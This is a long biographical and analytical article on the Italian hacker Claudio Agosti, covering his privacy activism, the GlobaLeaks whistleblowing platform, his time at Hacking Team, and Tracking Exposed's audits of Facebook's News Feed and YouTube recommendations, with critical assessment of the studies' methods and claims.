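# Claudio Agosti: from Italian privacy activism to Tracking Exposed and AI Forensics

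## Hacking, privacy activism and GlobaLeaks, 2000–2015

Claudio Agosti is a self-taught Italian hacker who goes by vecna online, after a villain in the game Dungeons & Dragons. He develops free software, which anyone may run, study, change and share. He helped create GlobaLeaks, a program that newsrooms, charities and public bodies use to receive anonymous reports of wrongdoing. In 2016 he started Tracking Exposed, a collective that studied the algorithms of Facebook, YouTube and other platforms, and he later co-founded its successor, AI Forensics.

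Agosti's work on platforms matters because outsiders can see so little of a recommender system, the algorithm that selects and orders what a platform shows each user. Companies treat the details as a business secret. Agosti built tools for algorithm audits, which systematically test how an algorithm behaves, and he and his colleagues ran them without the companies' help. He began this after some fifteen years of work on network security, anonymity tools and whistleblowing software, and he regards it all as the same work. In *Facebook's Algorithm Shapes Our Lives. This Hacker Wants to Find Out How*, a 2019 profile by Alexander Fanta for the German news site netzpolitik.org, he said that the struggle over who owns data and who controls knowledge is always the same, "only with different faces".

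### Network tools and SniffJoke

Agosti dropped out of university in 1999 after a few months. He told Fanta he was learning more from s0ftpr0ject (also s0ft Project, or s0ftpj), a hacker group he talked to over internet chat. According to Fanta, he learned to write viruses and hack networks. An Italian contributor to *International Scenes* (2008), a survey in the hacker magazine Phrack, described the group as virus writers, system operators, hardware experts and privacy researchers who held workshops around Italy. In 1998 the group helped start an e-zine, Butchered From Inside, which published hacking techniques but not ready-to-use attack code. In 2001 the e-zine's contributors argued at length over whether hacking could be apolitical.

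The security archive Packet Storm, in *Files from vecna*, lists twenty items that Agosti published between March 2000 and May 2011, and credits seventeen of them to s0ftpj as well. The early ones include a tool for hijacking terminal sessions and a patch that hid a traffic-recording program from detection. In 2002 he posted attack code for an email program and a chat program. Later items focus more on anonymity, including two tools for anonymous connections in a batch from March 2007. This fits the Chaos Computer Club's *Claudio ࿓ vecna*, his 2014 speaker biography, in which he dated his commitment to privacy research and advocacy to 2002. The shift was probably less clear-cut than the list suggests, because Packet Storm gives the dates of posting, and Agosti's own slides date Innova, a framework in the 2007 batch, to 2001.

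He kept returning to a tool called SniffJoke. A sniffer is a program that records network traffic and pieces the conversations back together. SniffJoke ran on the user's Linux computer and mixed misleading traffic into the connection, so that the intended recipient still got the message but an eavesdropper reassembled it wrongly. The recipient's computer needed no special software. The developers wrote on the Camp 2011 Public Wiki's *SniffJoke* (2011), a page for a hacker camp, that the tool made a connection "almost impossible to be correctly read" by passive wiretapping equipment. Kali Linux's *sniffjoke*, a package page for a version of Linux that security testers use, has nearly the same description.

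The evidence did not yet support that claim. In the slides for *SniffJoke 0.5* (2011), Agosti told a security conference that he was still looking for a laboratory where he could test the program against professional interception equipment, and admitted that "we have only theoretical hints!" He introduced himself in the same slides as an idealistic contributor to various projects, without a full-time job.

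In *SniffJoke* (2009), a talk he gave under the name vecna, Agosti said the program was meant to spread the contents of the talk as well as to defeat wiretaps. He argued that the public had come to want more internet monitoring because it feels like security, but that total control catches only the naive, creates an imbalance of power and brings new problems without solving the old ones. He conceded that someone examining a single target by hand could spot the fake traffic, and that an investigation has far more to go on than an intercepted connection. He was therefore aiming at mass collection, and was content to leave ordinary detective work more or less alone. He presented these claims on slides without cases or figures to support them, but the point about power recurs in almost everything he said afterwards.

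### The Winston Smith Project

Agosti gave that talk partly as a member of the Winston Smith Project. Marco Calamari (2007), in *Il Progetto Winston Smith*, described it as an informal association that began in 1999 or 2000 to spread strong encryption to anyone who needed privacy or anonymity. It acted through an anonymous collective persona, named after the hero of Orwell's *1984*, to prove that the tools it recommended could work. The nine members behind the persona made their identities public so that nobody could interpret it as sinister.

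They ran an annual conference in Florence called e-privacy, as well as the Italian edition of the Big Brother Awards, given to the year's worst privacy violators. They also drafted a bill requiring anyone who collected personal data automatically to delete it within 90 days, unless they declared the processing to the data protection authority. A member of parliament introduced it in September 2006, and by the following May it was in committee. They were always short of money. According to Calamari (2008), in *Progetto Winston Smith*, the members were paying for seven servers, which provided more than twenty anonymity services to the public. Their first open appeal for funds had raised 15 euros, while hosting one of the servers cost 700 euros a year.

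In *La privacy secondo Winnie*, Agosti and Calamari (2009) reviewed the project's year at e-privacy. They credited the project with new software for protecting transmissions, evidently SniffJoke, since the slides link to it. They argued that Orwell had foreseen surveillance but imagined a totalitarian state behind it, an antagonist any reader can recognise, whereas in reality the lines between security and privacy, information and advertising, and statistics and profiling had blurred. They added that Facebook had surged in popularity in Italy that year and that the mainstream media misunderstood its risks.

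They expected people to face two compromises. The first was between the strength of social networks and the convenience of free services on one side, and the safety of keeping data separate on the other. The second came from a debate that set "security" against "privacy", in which outside messaging shaped people's perceptions of both more than any rational measurement did. Calamari had made a gloomier slide the year before, comparing privacy activists to early Christians keeping a flame alive in the catacombs. The talk was short and gave these points only a few lines. In 2009 Agosti had a diagnosis of profiling but had not yet collected data on it.

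### Hacking Team and the 2015 leak

Earlier, in 2006, Agosti went to work for Hacking Team, a Milan company that tested clients' security and also developed spyware for police forces. This job has attracted more questions than any of his others. The company's product, Remote Control System, let an operator read a target's messages, record keystrokes and switch on the microphone or camera. In July 2015 an intruder published more than 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including many of Agosti's old emails. Journalists and activists found from the files that the company had sold to repressive governments, including those of Sudan and Saudi Arabia.

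In *I Worked at Hacking Team, My Emails Were Leaked*, an essay for the technology site Gizmodo that same month, Agosti wrote that his only duty had been penetration testing, which meant breaking into the networks of private Italian companies, at their request, to find weak points. He wrote that he had nothing to do with the spyware and resigned "long before malware became the core business". Four years later he told Fanta that he had known about the first prototype of the surveillance software, for the Italian market, and had felt uneasy about making money from other people's insecurity. He denied any part in the deals with authoritarian regimes.

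The two accounts are compatible, since Agosti could have known of the product without working on it, but a reader of the essay alone would not have guessed that he knew. According to the company's leaked customer list, it first sold to Italy's postal police in 2004 and to Spain's intelligence service in 2006, while the other buyers date from 2008 onwards. The word "prototype" may therefore understate what the company was offering while he was there, though it seems right that most of the spyware business came later. The evidence for his duties and his reasons for leaving is mainly his own account. Fanta's only quotation from the leaked emails is the company's co-founder David Vincenzetti praising Agosti's "extraordinary technical abilities".

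Working for such a firm carried a stigma in the circles Agosti came from. In 2008, the Italian contributor to Phrack complained that an "alarming" number of former members of the underground now helped computer-crime police or worked for companies that supplied the police with malware. The contributor thought the resulting mistrust was killing the scene.

Agosti's essay is mostly about what should follow from the leak. He called it a leak in the public interest because it harmed individuals and the company less than it could benefit society, by proving that the firm had served dictatorships and giving citizens a chance to press for regulation. The company had warned that its code was now publicly available. Agosti thought this was propaganda, because such tools depend on secrecy. Once an attack technique is public it is "burned", since software makers can close the hole and antivirus firms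 can recognise the code. He was partly right, as Adobe repaired the most prominent flaw, in its Flash software, three days after the breach. But he went too far in concluding that the technology could no longer endanger society, because anyone can use a published attack until the flaw is repaired, and long afterwards on machines that have not been updated.

On state malware in general he singled out three possible features that would make it unfit for a democracy:

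- An evidence planter lets the operator place false evidence on a suspect's device.
- A kill switch lets the vendor shut down a customer's system, which gives a private company more control over an investigation than the state has.
- A backdoor makes the software behave differently under some hidden condition, so that its developers could, for example, blind it to themselves.

He wrote that nobody should trust the tool if even one of these was present. He did not claim to have found all of them in Hacking Team's code. His only statement about the kill switch was that company documents mentioned it as a crisis procedure.

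Agosti wanted to ban the whole market in tools for compromising people's data, but immediately called this a "complete utopia" because armies and intelligence agencies would ignore the ban. Failing that, he proposed strict regulation of when and where the state may use such tools. An independent body of technicians would inspect the code and sign it cryptographically if it could observe but not alter anything. But he also asked who would appoint the inspectors, since the Italian state had been among the company's top buyers and had supported its exports to Sudan. He left open this question, which is a fair objection to his own scheme.

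The essay ends with a conflict that affected him personally. He thought radical transparency, meaning the unedited publication of everything on a subject, was essential until the law catches up with digital power. But he also called it "not holy", because it permanently exposes the private details of people who have done nothing of public concern, and wrote that people like him "can just live with that". He advised employees of dubious businesses to blow the whistle themselves while the damage could still be contained, before somebody else leaked everything. By then he had spent almost five years working on whistleblowing software.

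### How GlobaLeaks works

GlobaLeaks began in December 2010 as a proposed alternative to WikiLeaks, which was then publishing its major disclosures. The first developers, Agosti, Arturo Filastò, Fabio Pietrosanti, Giovanni Pellerano and Michele Orrù, showed a prototype in September 2011. GlobaLeaks is software that any organisation can use to set up its own site, whereas WikiLeaks was a single site with one set of editors.

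A source starts by opening the organisation's site, preferably through Tor, a network that passes a connection through several relays so that no single relay has both the user's address and the destination. The Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart* explains that the site is a hidden service, which runs inside the network and conceals its own location too. The people who run the site do not learn the source's internet address. Somebody watching the source's connection can tell that Tor is in use, but not which site the source is visiting.

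The source fills in a form, attaches any files and receives a random 16-digit receipt number. The source can use that number to return later to read and answer questions, without giving a name or an email address. Agosti (2013) said in his e-privacy talk that year, *GlobaLeaks come esempio di protezione architetturale*, that recipients can communicate with the source only through the platform.

Encryption protects the report in between. Each recipient has a public key, which can only lock a message, and a linked private key, which opens it. In 2013 the software used PGP, a long-established encryption program, for this. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, the present version creates both keys when a recipient first logs in and stores the private key in a form that only the recipient's password unlocks. The system locks each report for the recipients the site's administrator has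 chosen, such as a newspaper's reporters or an anti-corruption office. They read and check the report and decide what to do with it.

Agosti explained why the developers hold none of this using the example of Lavabit, an encrypted email service that closed in August 2013 under pressure from the US government. He said that collecting only necessary data, letting only legitimate users see it and watching for anomalies do not protect a service against a hidden backdoor or pressure on its technical staff. His answer was to divide the roles so that little can be extracted from any one person. The administrator is publicly responsible and therefore the first to come under pressure, but keeps no logs or internet addresses and cannot read the reports. The developers only publish the code, which anyone can inspect for backdoors, and do not know which sites exist unless the operators ask for help.

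The division is less strict today than in his slides. Optional key escrow lets an organisation recover accounts when people lose their passwords, but GlobaLeaks warns that administrators who hold the escrow keys could then get into other users' accounts and data. Each organisation now chooses whether to lock its administrators out, and a source may find it hard to check which option it chose.

### Results and limits

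WildLeaks, a site for reporting wildlife crime, has the best figures of any GlobaLeaks deployment. The Elephant Action League, a conservation group, opened it in 2014. The Whistleblowing International Network's *WildLeaks, the first report!* (2020) records that the site was made with GlobaLeaks and the Hermes Center, the association that Agosti and his colleagues had set up around the software. A few months after the launch, the league's Andrea Crosta told The World that 24 leaks had looked good and reliable and that his group was about to investigate three (*new website steps battle against wildlife crime*, 2014). Most concerned ivory trafficking in Africa and Asia.

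Over six years the site received more than 300 submissions from over 30 countries, according to the league's own report, summarised in Whistleblower Network News's *Earth League International Releases Extensive Report on WildLeaks and Environmental Whistleblowing*. The staff judged about a quarter of them interesting, and a dozen started or contributed to an investigation. They also passed more than 25 to police, partner groups or the press. A dozen in six years is a modest result, though the league had little money for publicity and some of the cases were serious, such as ivory shipments into Hong Kong. In a 2015 interview, openDemocracy's *Totally unbalanced power*, Agosti said that WildLeaks had led to the arrest of "one of the main ivory poachers" a week earlier. He gave no name or place, so the claim rests on his word.

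The Investigative Reporting Project Italy (IRPI) opened IRPILeaks for tips on corruption and organised crime, but much of the work still fell to people. In the launch announcement, IRPI promised to study every submission and publish only what proved to be of public interest. Agosti, speaking for the Hermes Center in the same announcement, said that technology could not solve the problems of people who suffer in silence, but could make it easier to reach someone willing to listen and investigate.

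In *Il ruolo dell'anonimato nelle tecnologie abilitanti*, a 2012 talk in Turin, Agosti defined anonymity as a property of an internet connection only, not of the data or a person's social ties. If only four employees ever saw a memo, Tor cannot hide that one of them leaked it. He described Tor as the state of the art but "not infallible". He saw its value in hiding that two people had been in contact, because a worker can suffer for having talked to a journalist, whatever they discussed.

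Other weak points lie on the source's computer. GlobaLeaks' *Technical Documentation* lists browser history, file metadata and malware among the threats that remain. An outside review, Least Authority's *GlobaLeaks audit report*, found several faults in the code, including a case in which unencrypted files stayed on the server. The system also assumes that recipients are honest, as the developers acknowledge in GlobaLeaks' *Threat model*.

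Agosti counted 30 users of GlobaLeaks in late 2013, and by 2018 the Hermes Center put the number at more than 300 organisations, including Italy's anti-corruption authority and Barcelona's city hall. In *A Word on GlobaLeaks*, the Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, judged the software considerably easier to install than its rival SecureDrop but left it out of a study because no news organisation in the United States, Canada or Britain was using it.

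People can use an anonymous inbox to send malicious reports as well as honest ones. Agosti told openDemocracy that whistleblowing is for people who want to speak out in the public interest and could be in danger because of it. Totalitarian states had also encouraged citizens to report their neighbours, and he did not want to help revive that, so he insisted that a journalist or lawyer receive the reports. In Italy, he said, people tend to associate whistleblowing with snitching. He did not meet his own definition of a whistleblower, and in the Hacking Team essay he asked readers not to mistake him for one.

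### The Hermes Center and Trackography

Sources differ on when the Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights was founded. Fanta writes that Agosti helped found it in 2008. According to the center's own history, in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2018), it originated with the start of GlobaLeaks, which needed an organisation behind it, and was formally registered in 2012. The later date is correct, because the Hermes Center's *ANNOUNCE*, the founders' public announcement, describes a non-profit created to manage GlobaLeaks and related projects that already existed. Its first members had all belonged to the Winston Smith Project, so 2008 may reflect Agosti's earlier activism among the same people.

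He was the center's president when IRPILeaks opened and later its vice president, according to his openDemocracy author page. Much of the early money for GlobaLeaks came from programmes financed by the US government, including USAID and Radio Free Asia. This funding was somewhat at odds with the group's wariness of states, though anyone can inspect the code it paid for because GlobaLeaks is free software.

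In 2014 Agosti's focus shifted from helping people stay hidden to studying the companies that track them. He spent most of that year on Trackography, a project of the Berlin non-profit Tactical Tech, and was leading it when the Council of Europe published *Speakers of the 2015 forum* (2015). He called it a "global observatory of the tracking business". It aimed to make users aware of how companies follow them around the web and store what they learn.

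More or less at that forum's invitation, he set out his view of corporate surveillance in the interview with openDemocracy. He said state surveillance was a big problem, but surveillance by corporations was "even worse". Companies probably held more data than intelligence agencies did, he said, and they collected it under terms of service that they wrote themselves and users hardly read. By his count, a tweet, then only 140 characters long, came with more than a thousand pieces of metadata, which he saw as the real asset. He also argued that a foreign company is less accountable to the people it watches than the local police are.

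Agosti himself acknowledged that secret services can jail people and Facebook cannot, but he replied that the scale of collection still shifts the balance of power. This does not fully answer the objection. His comparison is also uneven because it sets a foreign company against a local police force, and a foreign intelligence agency is no more accountable to an Italian citizen than Facebook is. Lavabit, his own example from 2013, also casts doubt on ranking Facebook as the greater threat, since a state that can force a company to hand over its data benefits from whatever the company has collected.

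The strongest part of Agosti's argument does not depend on the ranking. He said that many people had come to learn about issues and form their opinions on social media. Facebook had recently changed which stories some users saw to test the effect on their mood, and it was not accountable to them for it. In 2015 Agosti could not say what the company was showing to whom, and the next year he began a project to find out.

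## Measuring Facebook's News Feed, 2016–2018

Agosti started Tracking Exposed in the summer of 2016, when he decided he could no longer wait for platforms to correct themselves or for regulators to make them. In *Tracking Exposed Evolution*, Agosti (2023) wrote that he had regarded algorithms as "social policies" and therefore believed the public should be able to examine them. While Trackography had looked at how personal data was collected, the new project studied how Facebook used such data to fill its News Feed, the list of posts it shows each user.

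He explained the comparison with policy two years later, in a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's congress (Agosti 2018, *35c3 transcript*). He objected to a newspaper article that had measured Italian politicians' success on Facebook by their likes, comments and shares. He argued that such a total mixes up what a campaign spent on promotion, what citizens want, and what Facebook's hidden rules push up or down. Those rules affect what a whole society sees, much as a public policy does, yet only the company knows them. The comparison is loose, because people can leave Facebook more easily than a country. But Agosti's demand that users control the selection themselves doesn't depend on it. He told Fanta that to be free, a person "should have full control over this logic".

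### How fbtrex worked

The project's first tool was a browser extension called Facebook Tracking Exposed, or fbtrex. In the programme of a 2017 hacker camp, Agosti (2017) promised version 1.0 for that August, and complained that civil society had no scientifically reliable tool for judging what personalisation algorithms do. The extension worked in five steps:

1. A volunteer installed it and received a cryptographic key instead of a login, along with a pseudonym such as "papaya-shawarma-icecream".
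2. As the volunteer scrolled through Facebook, the extension checked the privacy setting of each post. It copied public posts and skipped those meant for friends only, and a bar above each post told the volunteer which it had done.
3. It sent the web code of the copied posts to the project's server, with the time at which each had appeared.
4. A program on the server, the parser, extracted details such as the publisher, the publication time and the numbers of likes and shares.
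5. The volunteer could then see how often each page or group had turned up in the feed.

Facebook kept changing its code, which broke the parser. Some mornings Agosti found that it had extracted nothing, and he had to repair it and run it again on the stored posts. Facebook also put the same decoy text into every post to stop outside programs from identifying advertisements. Although Agosti was a free-software developer, he kept the newest parser private in case Facebook read it and broke it.

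Agosti treated each volunteer's feed as personal data even though it contained only public posts, because the selection of posts reflects whom a person follows and what Facebook has inferred about them. Nobody outside the project could search the database freely, but he allowed queries about the whole collection if they revealed nothing about individuals. One such query, covering about 20,000 feeds from January 2018, showed that ads made up about a tenth of what people saw.

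### Three ways of collecting data

Agosti used the extension for scraping, data donation and sock puppets, which he grouped together as "collective observation".

Scraping means automatically collecting what a web page displays, and the other two methods rely on it. It records what Facebook showed a particular account at a particular moment, but not why Facebook showed it or which posts Facebook left out. To find the missing posts, researchers need a separate list of everything the pages published. At the time, they could get this list through Facebook's API, its official channel for giving data to outside programs, but by the end of 2018 Facebook had closed the access they used.

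In data donation, volunteers share what a platform shows them. Because this captures real people's feeds, the project could use it to estimate the share of advertising. But volunteers differ in their friends, pages and habits, so when two feeds differ, it is hard to tell how much of the difference Facebook caused. People who install an extension to donate data are also unlikely to be typical users.

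A sock puppet is an account that researchers create and control. They can give several accounts the same pages and visiting hours, then vary one thing. But an account with no friends gets an unusual feed, and each account takes work to set up and keep running.

Agosti wanted enough data to show how Facebook's algorithm directs people's attention. None of these methods can recover the algorithm's formula, and according to Fanta, he told the congress it was "not the goal to reverse engineer the algorithm", since nobody could guess all its variables.

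### The Argentine experiment

The World Wide Web Foundation, set up by the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, used fbtrex with sock-puppet accounts in Argentina in late 2017. Ávila, Ortiz Freuler and Fagan (2018) wrote the foundation's report, *The Invisible Curation of Content*. Agosti and his team supplied the tool and technical support, although Fanta's profile credits him with conducting the experiments.

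After a trial run around the October elections, the researchers created six profiles in December, all 30-year-old women in Buenos Aires. Each followed the pages of the same twenty news outlets, President Mauricio Macri and his predecessor, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner. A script opened Facebook for all six at the same times of day and scrolled past about 45 posts on each visit. After a week, two profiles liked thirty of Macri's posts, two liked thirty of Kirchner's, and two stayed neutral.

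The pages published 11,603 posts between 8 and 19 December. Facebook showed 2,071 of them, or 18%, to at least one of the six profiles. It showed 1,192, or about 10%, to one profile, Andrea.

Much of this gap comes from the limited number of posts the script loaded. It made about fifty visits per profile at 45 posts a visit, or some 2,250 posts including repeats, so no profile could have seen more than about a fifth of the total, even in a feed with no selection. The researchers acknowledged that the percentage depends on how much the pages publish and how far the user scrolls. The differences between profiles are harder to explain this way. Before any profile had liked anything, roughly half of the posts Andrea saw never reached another profile, Lucía, and vice versa, though the two visited within minutes of each other.

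The most striking result concerned violence against women, which had prompted large street protests in Argentina. None of the eleven posts containing the word "femicide" or the ten containing "raped" reached any of the six profiles, whereas six of the twenty containing "homicide" did. These numbers are small. If every post had an 18% chance of appearing, all eleven femicide posts would stay hidden about one time in nine. Adding the posts about rape brings that below 2%, but only if all 21 were independent, and posts about the same crimes probably aren't. Popularity does not fully explain the pattern, since some homicide stories had drawn fewer reactions and shares than the hidden ones. The results give reason to suspect that Facebook's selection worked against these stories, but the experiment cannot establish it.

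The political likes produced no clear result. Lucía, who had liked Kirchner's posts, then saw more about protests against the government but less about the repression of those protests. Ávila and colleagues could not confirm that the algorithm reacted to such slight signs of political interest.

### The Italian election study

Agosti and five computer scientists used a stronger signal in Italy a few weeks later, in an experiment described in *Biases in the Facebook News Feed* (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018). They asked some Italian voters to choose thirty public pages, six for each of five orientations: left, centre-left, right, far right and the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party. They then created six accounts with no friends, all following the thirty pages. Five of the accounts also each liked the pages of one orientation. The sixth, which they called undecided,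 liked none.

The test ran from 10 January to 6 March 2018, two days after the vote. The software scrolled through each feed once an hour from 7 am to 7 pm and stored what appeared, making thirteen snapshots a day. The team also downloaded every post the thirty pages had published. Some snapshots were missed because computers failed and Facebook sometimes showed pop-ups that needed a human answer. *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (Hargreaves, Agosti and colleagues, 2018), a longer paper on the same data, reports between 504 and 674 snapshots per account, out of a possible 728.

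To judge whether a page got more or less than its share, the team needed to know what a feed without selection would look like. They modelled the feed as a queue with K slots. Each new post enters at the top and pushes the others down, and the post in the last slot drops out. They used three measures:

- A publisher's occupancy is the average number of slots it fills, λᵢⱼ·K/λᵢ. Here λᵢⱼ is the rate at which publisher j's posts arrive in account i's feed, and λᵢ is the rate for all publishers together.
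- Its visibility is the probability that at least one of the K slots holds one of its posts, 1 − (1 − λᵢⱼ/λᵢ)ᴷ. The part in brackets is the chance that any one slot holds somebody else's post, and raising it to the power K gives the chance that all of them do.
- Its bias is its occupancy with Facebook's filtering minus the occupancy it would have if every published post entered the feed.

Suppose a publisher accounts for 10% of the posts arriving in a ten-slot feed. Its occupancy is 0.1 × 10, or one post, and its visibility is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Suppose it also wrote 30% of the posts published by the followed pages. In the top slot alone, where K = 1, its occupancy is 0.1 with filtering and would be 0.3 without, so its bias is −0.2. The team concentrated on the top slot because the filtering was strongest there and people click most on the first post.

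La Repubblica, a centre-left newspaper, had a strongly positive bias in all the feeds, even those of the far-right and Five Star accounts. Il Giornale, a right-wing newspaper, published more than any other page and about twice as much as La Repubblica, but its bias was negative for all six accounts. Only the right-wing account saw much of it.

The undecided account's feed was also skewed. Five Star posts appeared in its top slot far more often than expected from their number, and its biases resembled those of the right-wing account. Eight of the thirty pages hardly appeared in its feed, even across the first thirty slots.

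Hargreaves and colleagues concluded that the algorithm tends to reinforce the orientation a user expresses through likes. This was clearest for the centre-left account, where posts from liked pages held the top slot more than 70% of the time. The far-right account fits this conclusion less well, because its feed contained more centre-left posts than far-right ones. Far-right posts still made up about a quarter of its feed, a larger share than in any other account's. In the longer paper, the team tried to predict the feeds using only how much each page published and whether the account had liked it. These two factors explained 51% of the variation in occupancy across the first thirty slots but only 13% in the top slot, so other factors largely determined which post came first.

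The political slant also depends on what one measures. Counting posts by publisher had made centre-left pages look favoured. Leonardo Sanna later analysed the language in fbtrex's data from politically oriented accounts and found right-wing ideology dominant across the profiles, according to Tracking Exposed's *Analysis & Publications*.

### What six accounts can show

The team admitted that six accounts was a small number, and explained that each needed a full Facebook registration. They thought the six still gave a representative view of Facebook's biases, and planned to run tens of accounts in future, including several with similar profiles. Agosti was more cautious in his congress talk, where he said the test was "not a statistically representative analysis".

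His caution was justified because the researchers had only one account for each orientation. They had assigned the likes themselves, which helped isolate their effect, but in Argentina matching profiles had differed by about half before anyone liked anything. A difference between the Italian left-wing and right-wing accounts could therefore come from the likes or from the kind of variation that separated Andrea from Lucía. The team calculated confidence intervals by resampling the collected posts a thousand times. This measures how much the result might vary with a different draw of posts, but not how much it might vary with a different left-wing account.

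They also conceded, in a passage on Facebook's policies, that they had used fake accounts. They argued that accounts without friends had very little effect on the system, and said they removed the accounts after each experiment. They also acknowledged that their simple queue could not account for the stronger filtering at the top of the feed.

The finding on La Repubblica is better supported than the one on likes because it recurred across accounts with different likes. It suggests that something about the newspaper or its posts mattered, but doesn't show what.

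### Was there a secret list?

In 2023 Agosti said Facebook had a list to determine which news was credible, which he called a "shocking discovery". He cited La Repubblica's presence in every feed as the evidence. He wrote that *An Ugly Truth*, a 2021 book about Facebook by Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, had confirmed this.

He had been much less certain at the time. Tactical Tech's *Italy*, a June 2018 summary of a report he wrote with the journalist Fabio Chiusi, said it was impossible to explain such disparities without more of Facebook's data. That December he told an audience about the explanations Italians had offered him. Some thought Facebook favoured La Repubblica because it was more bipartisan, others because it had more likes, and others that Facebook was penalising Il Giornale for publishing so much. He found each explanation troubling if true but did not rule any of them out,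 saying, "We don't have a definitive answer".

Il Giornale's posting volume could explain its negative bias. Any rule that limits how often one page appears would push the busiest page below its unfiltered share and leave more room for the rest, even if Facebook made no judgement of the page's credibility. Hargreaves and colleagues suggested that Facebook might filter newspapers less than parties and candidates, but noted that Il Giornale, also a newspaper, did not fit this pattern.

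There was some reason to suspect that Facebook ranked news sources by credibility. On 19 January 2018, nine days into the Italian test, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, publicly announced that Facebook would prioritise publications "that the community rates as trustworthy". But according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook to Rank News Sources by Quality to Battle Misinformation*, the change applied only to users in the United States. Facebook had also announced a week earlier that people would see less public content, including news, so the Italian averages may combine feeds from before and after a change in the algorithm.

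The passage Agosti quotes from the book describes the days after the US presidential election of November 2020, when Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved an emergency change. It gave more weight to the "news ecosystem quality" scores, a secret internal ranking of news publishers. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel had already reported this in the New York Times, in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020). In an extract quoted by Media Matters, they wrote that the scores typically played only a minor role in what people saw.

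The book establishes that Facebook secretly scored publishers and could use the scores to change what people saw, so Agosti was right that this was possible. But the quoted passage doesn't mention Italy, La Repubblica or early 2018, which was more than two and a half years before the events it describes. If the scores already existed then but played only a minor role, they would hardly explain such a large effect. His claim that Facebook used the list to shape political discourse "in countries around the world" also goes well beyond the passage. The inference is possible but unconfirmed. Testing it would have required many more newspapers of varying reputation, and a comparison of those with similar popularity and output.

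### Who should control the feed

In Tracking Exposed's manifesto of July 2018, Agosti proposed what he called algorithm diversity. He wrote that people need algorithms to manage the flood of information, but should regard them as "an extension of our will" and be able to build their own and change them at any time. Those without the skills could rely on a community that shares, compares and criticises algorithms.

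Ávila and colleagues had recommended a chronological feed as Facebook's default. Among the thirty Italian pages, that rule would have given the most space to Il Giornale because it published the most. In the longer Italian paper, Hargreaves and colleagues proposed alternatives. One gives every page the same average space however much it publishes, so each of thirty pages would fill an average of one slot in a feed of thirty. Another divides the space according to weights that reflect the user's preferences. Any of these rules favours somebody, but users could know which rule they were getting and change it.

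Agosti built a small example himself, an experimental service that let people follow a topic through the public posts fbtrex's volunteers had collected. He preferred simple tools without machine learning and accepted that they would not be the best at first.

He also raised the main objection to his own idea in the congress talk. He compared it to the old hope that a distributed network would inform everyone, and said that people left to choose for themselves had already formed closed bubbles of extreme and anti-scientific opinion. He still thought it unacceptable for one company to decide what deserved to be seen, and expected a solution somewhere in the middle. In *Thinking Outside the Black-Box* (2020), Reviglio and Agosti argued that public institutions and civil society should help develop public algorithms alongside users.

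## University research on YouTube and Pornhub, 2018–2021

Agosti returned to university life through DATACTIVE, a project that studied activists like him. The media scholar Stefania Milan led it at the University of Amsterdam with funding from the European Research Council (ERC). According to *Data activism*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, the team asked how citizens resist mass data collection, how social movements use big data, and how both affect civil society across borders. By June 2021 it had interviewed more than 250 human rights defenders, software developers and policy advocates.

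Agosti joined as a research associate under Milan. He had no degree, but he had a working tool, and Milan's group wanted to intervene in what it studied as well as describe it. In *Welcome to DATACTIVE's spinoff ALEX!*, Hoang and Milan announced a project built on fbtrex's code and called it "data activism in practice". *Know your algorithm*, EU DisinfoLab's profile of Agosti's work, presents the academic label as important for the project's legitimacy and for finding collaborators.

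The new project, Algorithms Exposed (ALEX), had an ERC Proof of Concept grant, which helps researchers turn earlier ERC work into something people can use. It ran from 1 December 2018 to 29 February 2020, according to CORDIS's *ALgorithms EXposed. Investigating Automated Personalization and Filtering for Research and Activism*. The grant was €149,922, which Agosti called substantial. It was about a tenth of DATACTIVE's grant, but it let a volunteer collective pay a team. By the end of the project, the team had working extensions for Facebook, YouTube and Amazon, and a dashboard where users could examine their own feeds.

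Agosti was the lead developer. Davide Beraldo, a postdoctoral researcher, worked with him to make the analyses easier to replicate. Salvatore Romano coordinated several of the YouTube projects and became Tracking Exposed's head of research.

In an interview published with the announcement, Agosti told Milan he wanted data that would show how far readers, publishers and platforms were each responsible for misinformation. He also said the Argentine and Italian tests gave evidence that Facebook was designed to show less diverse information to people who behave like populists or fascists. The tests did not give evidence of this, because the Italian study had only one far-right account and no test of that size can show what a company designed its system to do.

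### Recording YouTube's recommendations

The YouTube extension, ytTREX, worked much like fbtrex but recorded the videos that YouTube recommended beside whatever a volunteer was watching. According to *YTTREX* (Sanna, Romano and colleagues, 2020), much of the information came from a label YouTube provides for accessibility, which combines a video's title, publisher, age, length and number of views. YouTube translates the label, so the parser had to recognise the fixed words in each language. The extension noted whether the volunteer was logged in, but not to which account.

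In June 2019 a dozen people at a summer school in Amsterdam, including Agosti, Beraldo and Romano, used the tool to compare personalised browsers with clean ones, which give YouTube no viewing history. Agosti illustrated the result with two diagrams but gave no figures. One diagram showed the recommendations that participants shared in clean browsers, and the other showed the differences after YouTube had collected data on their behaviour. Even a clean browser isn't fully neutral, because YouTube can still infer the user's location. Sanna and colleagues made the same point about Chrome's private mode.

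### The Covid-19 test

The team's published study began with a public call for volunteers on 25 March 2020. Tracking Exposed gave them two days to open YouTube's homepage, then five BBC videos about Covid-19 in Chinese, Spanish, English, Portuguese and Arabic, and then the homepage again. The researchers suspected that YouTube removed conspiracy theories less thoroughly in languages other than English, and chose the BBC as an equally trustworthy starting point in all five.

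Sixty-eight people took part. Sanna and colleagues analysed the first twenty recommendations beside each video. Of the videos recommended, 57% appeared only once in the experiment and about 17% appeared more than five times. The researchers concluded that "the filter bubble is real", but they could neither confirm nor reject their original suspicion about languages.

The 57% is a share of the different videos, so a video recommended to forty people counts only once. The same percentages imply that videos appearing only once filled at most about 27% of the recommendation slots.

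Sanna and colleagues also proposed measuring filter bubbles with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the videos appear equally often and approaches 1 when a few take nearly all the slots. They found a value above 0.5 and wrote that a higher value would mean a stronger bubble. This doesn't work at the extremes. If all 68 people had received the same twenty videos, the coefficient would be 0. Personalisation would be complete if each person had received twenty videos that nobody else saw, but the coefficient would still be 0 because all 1,360 videos would appear exactly once.

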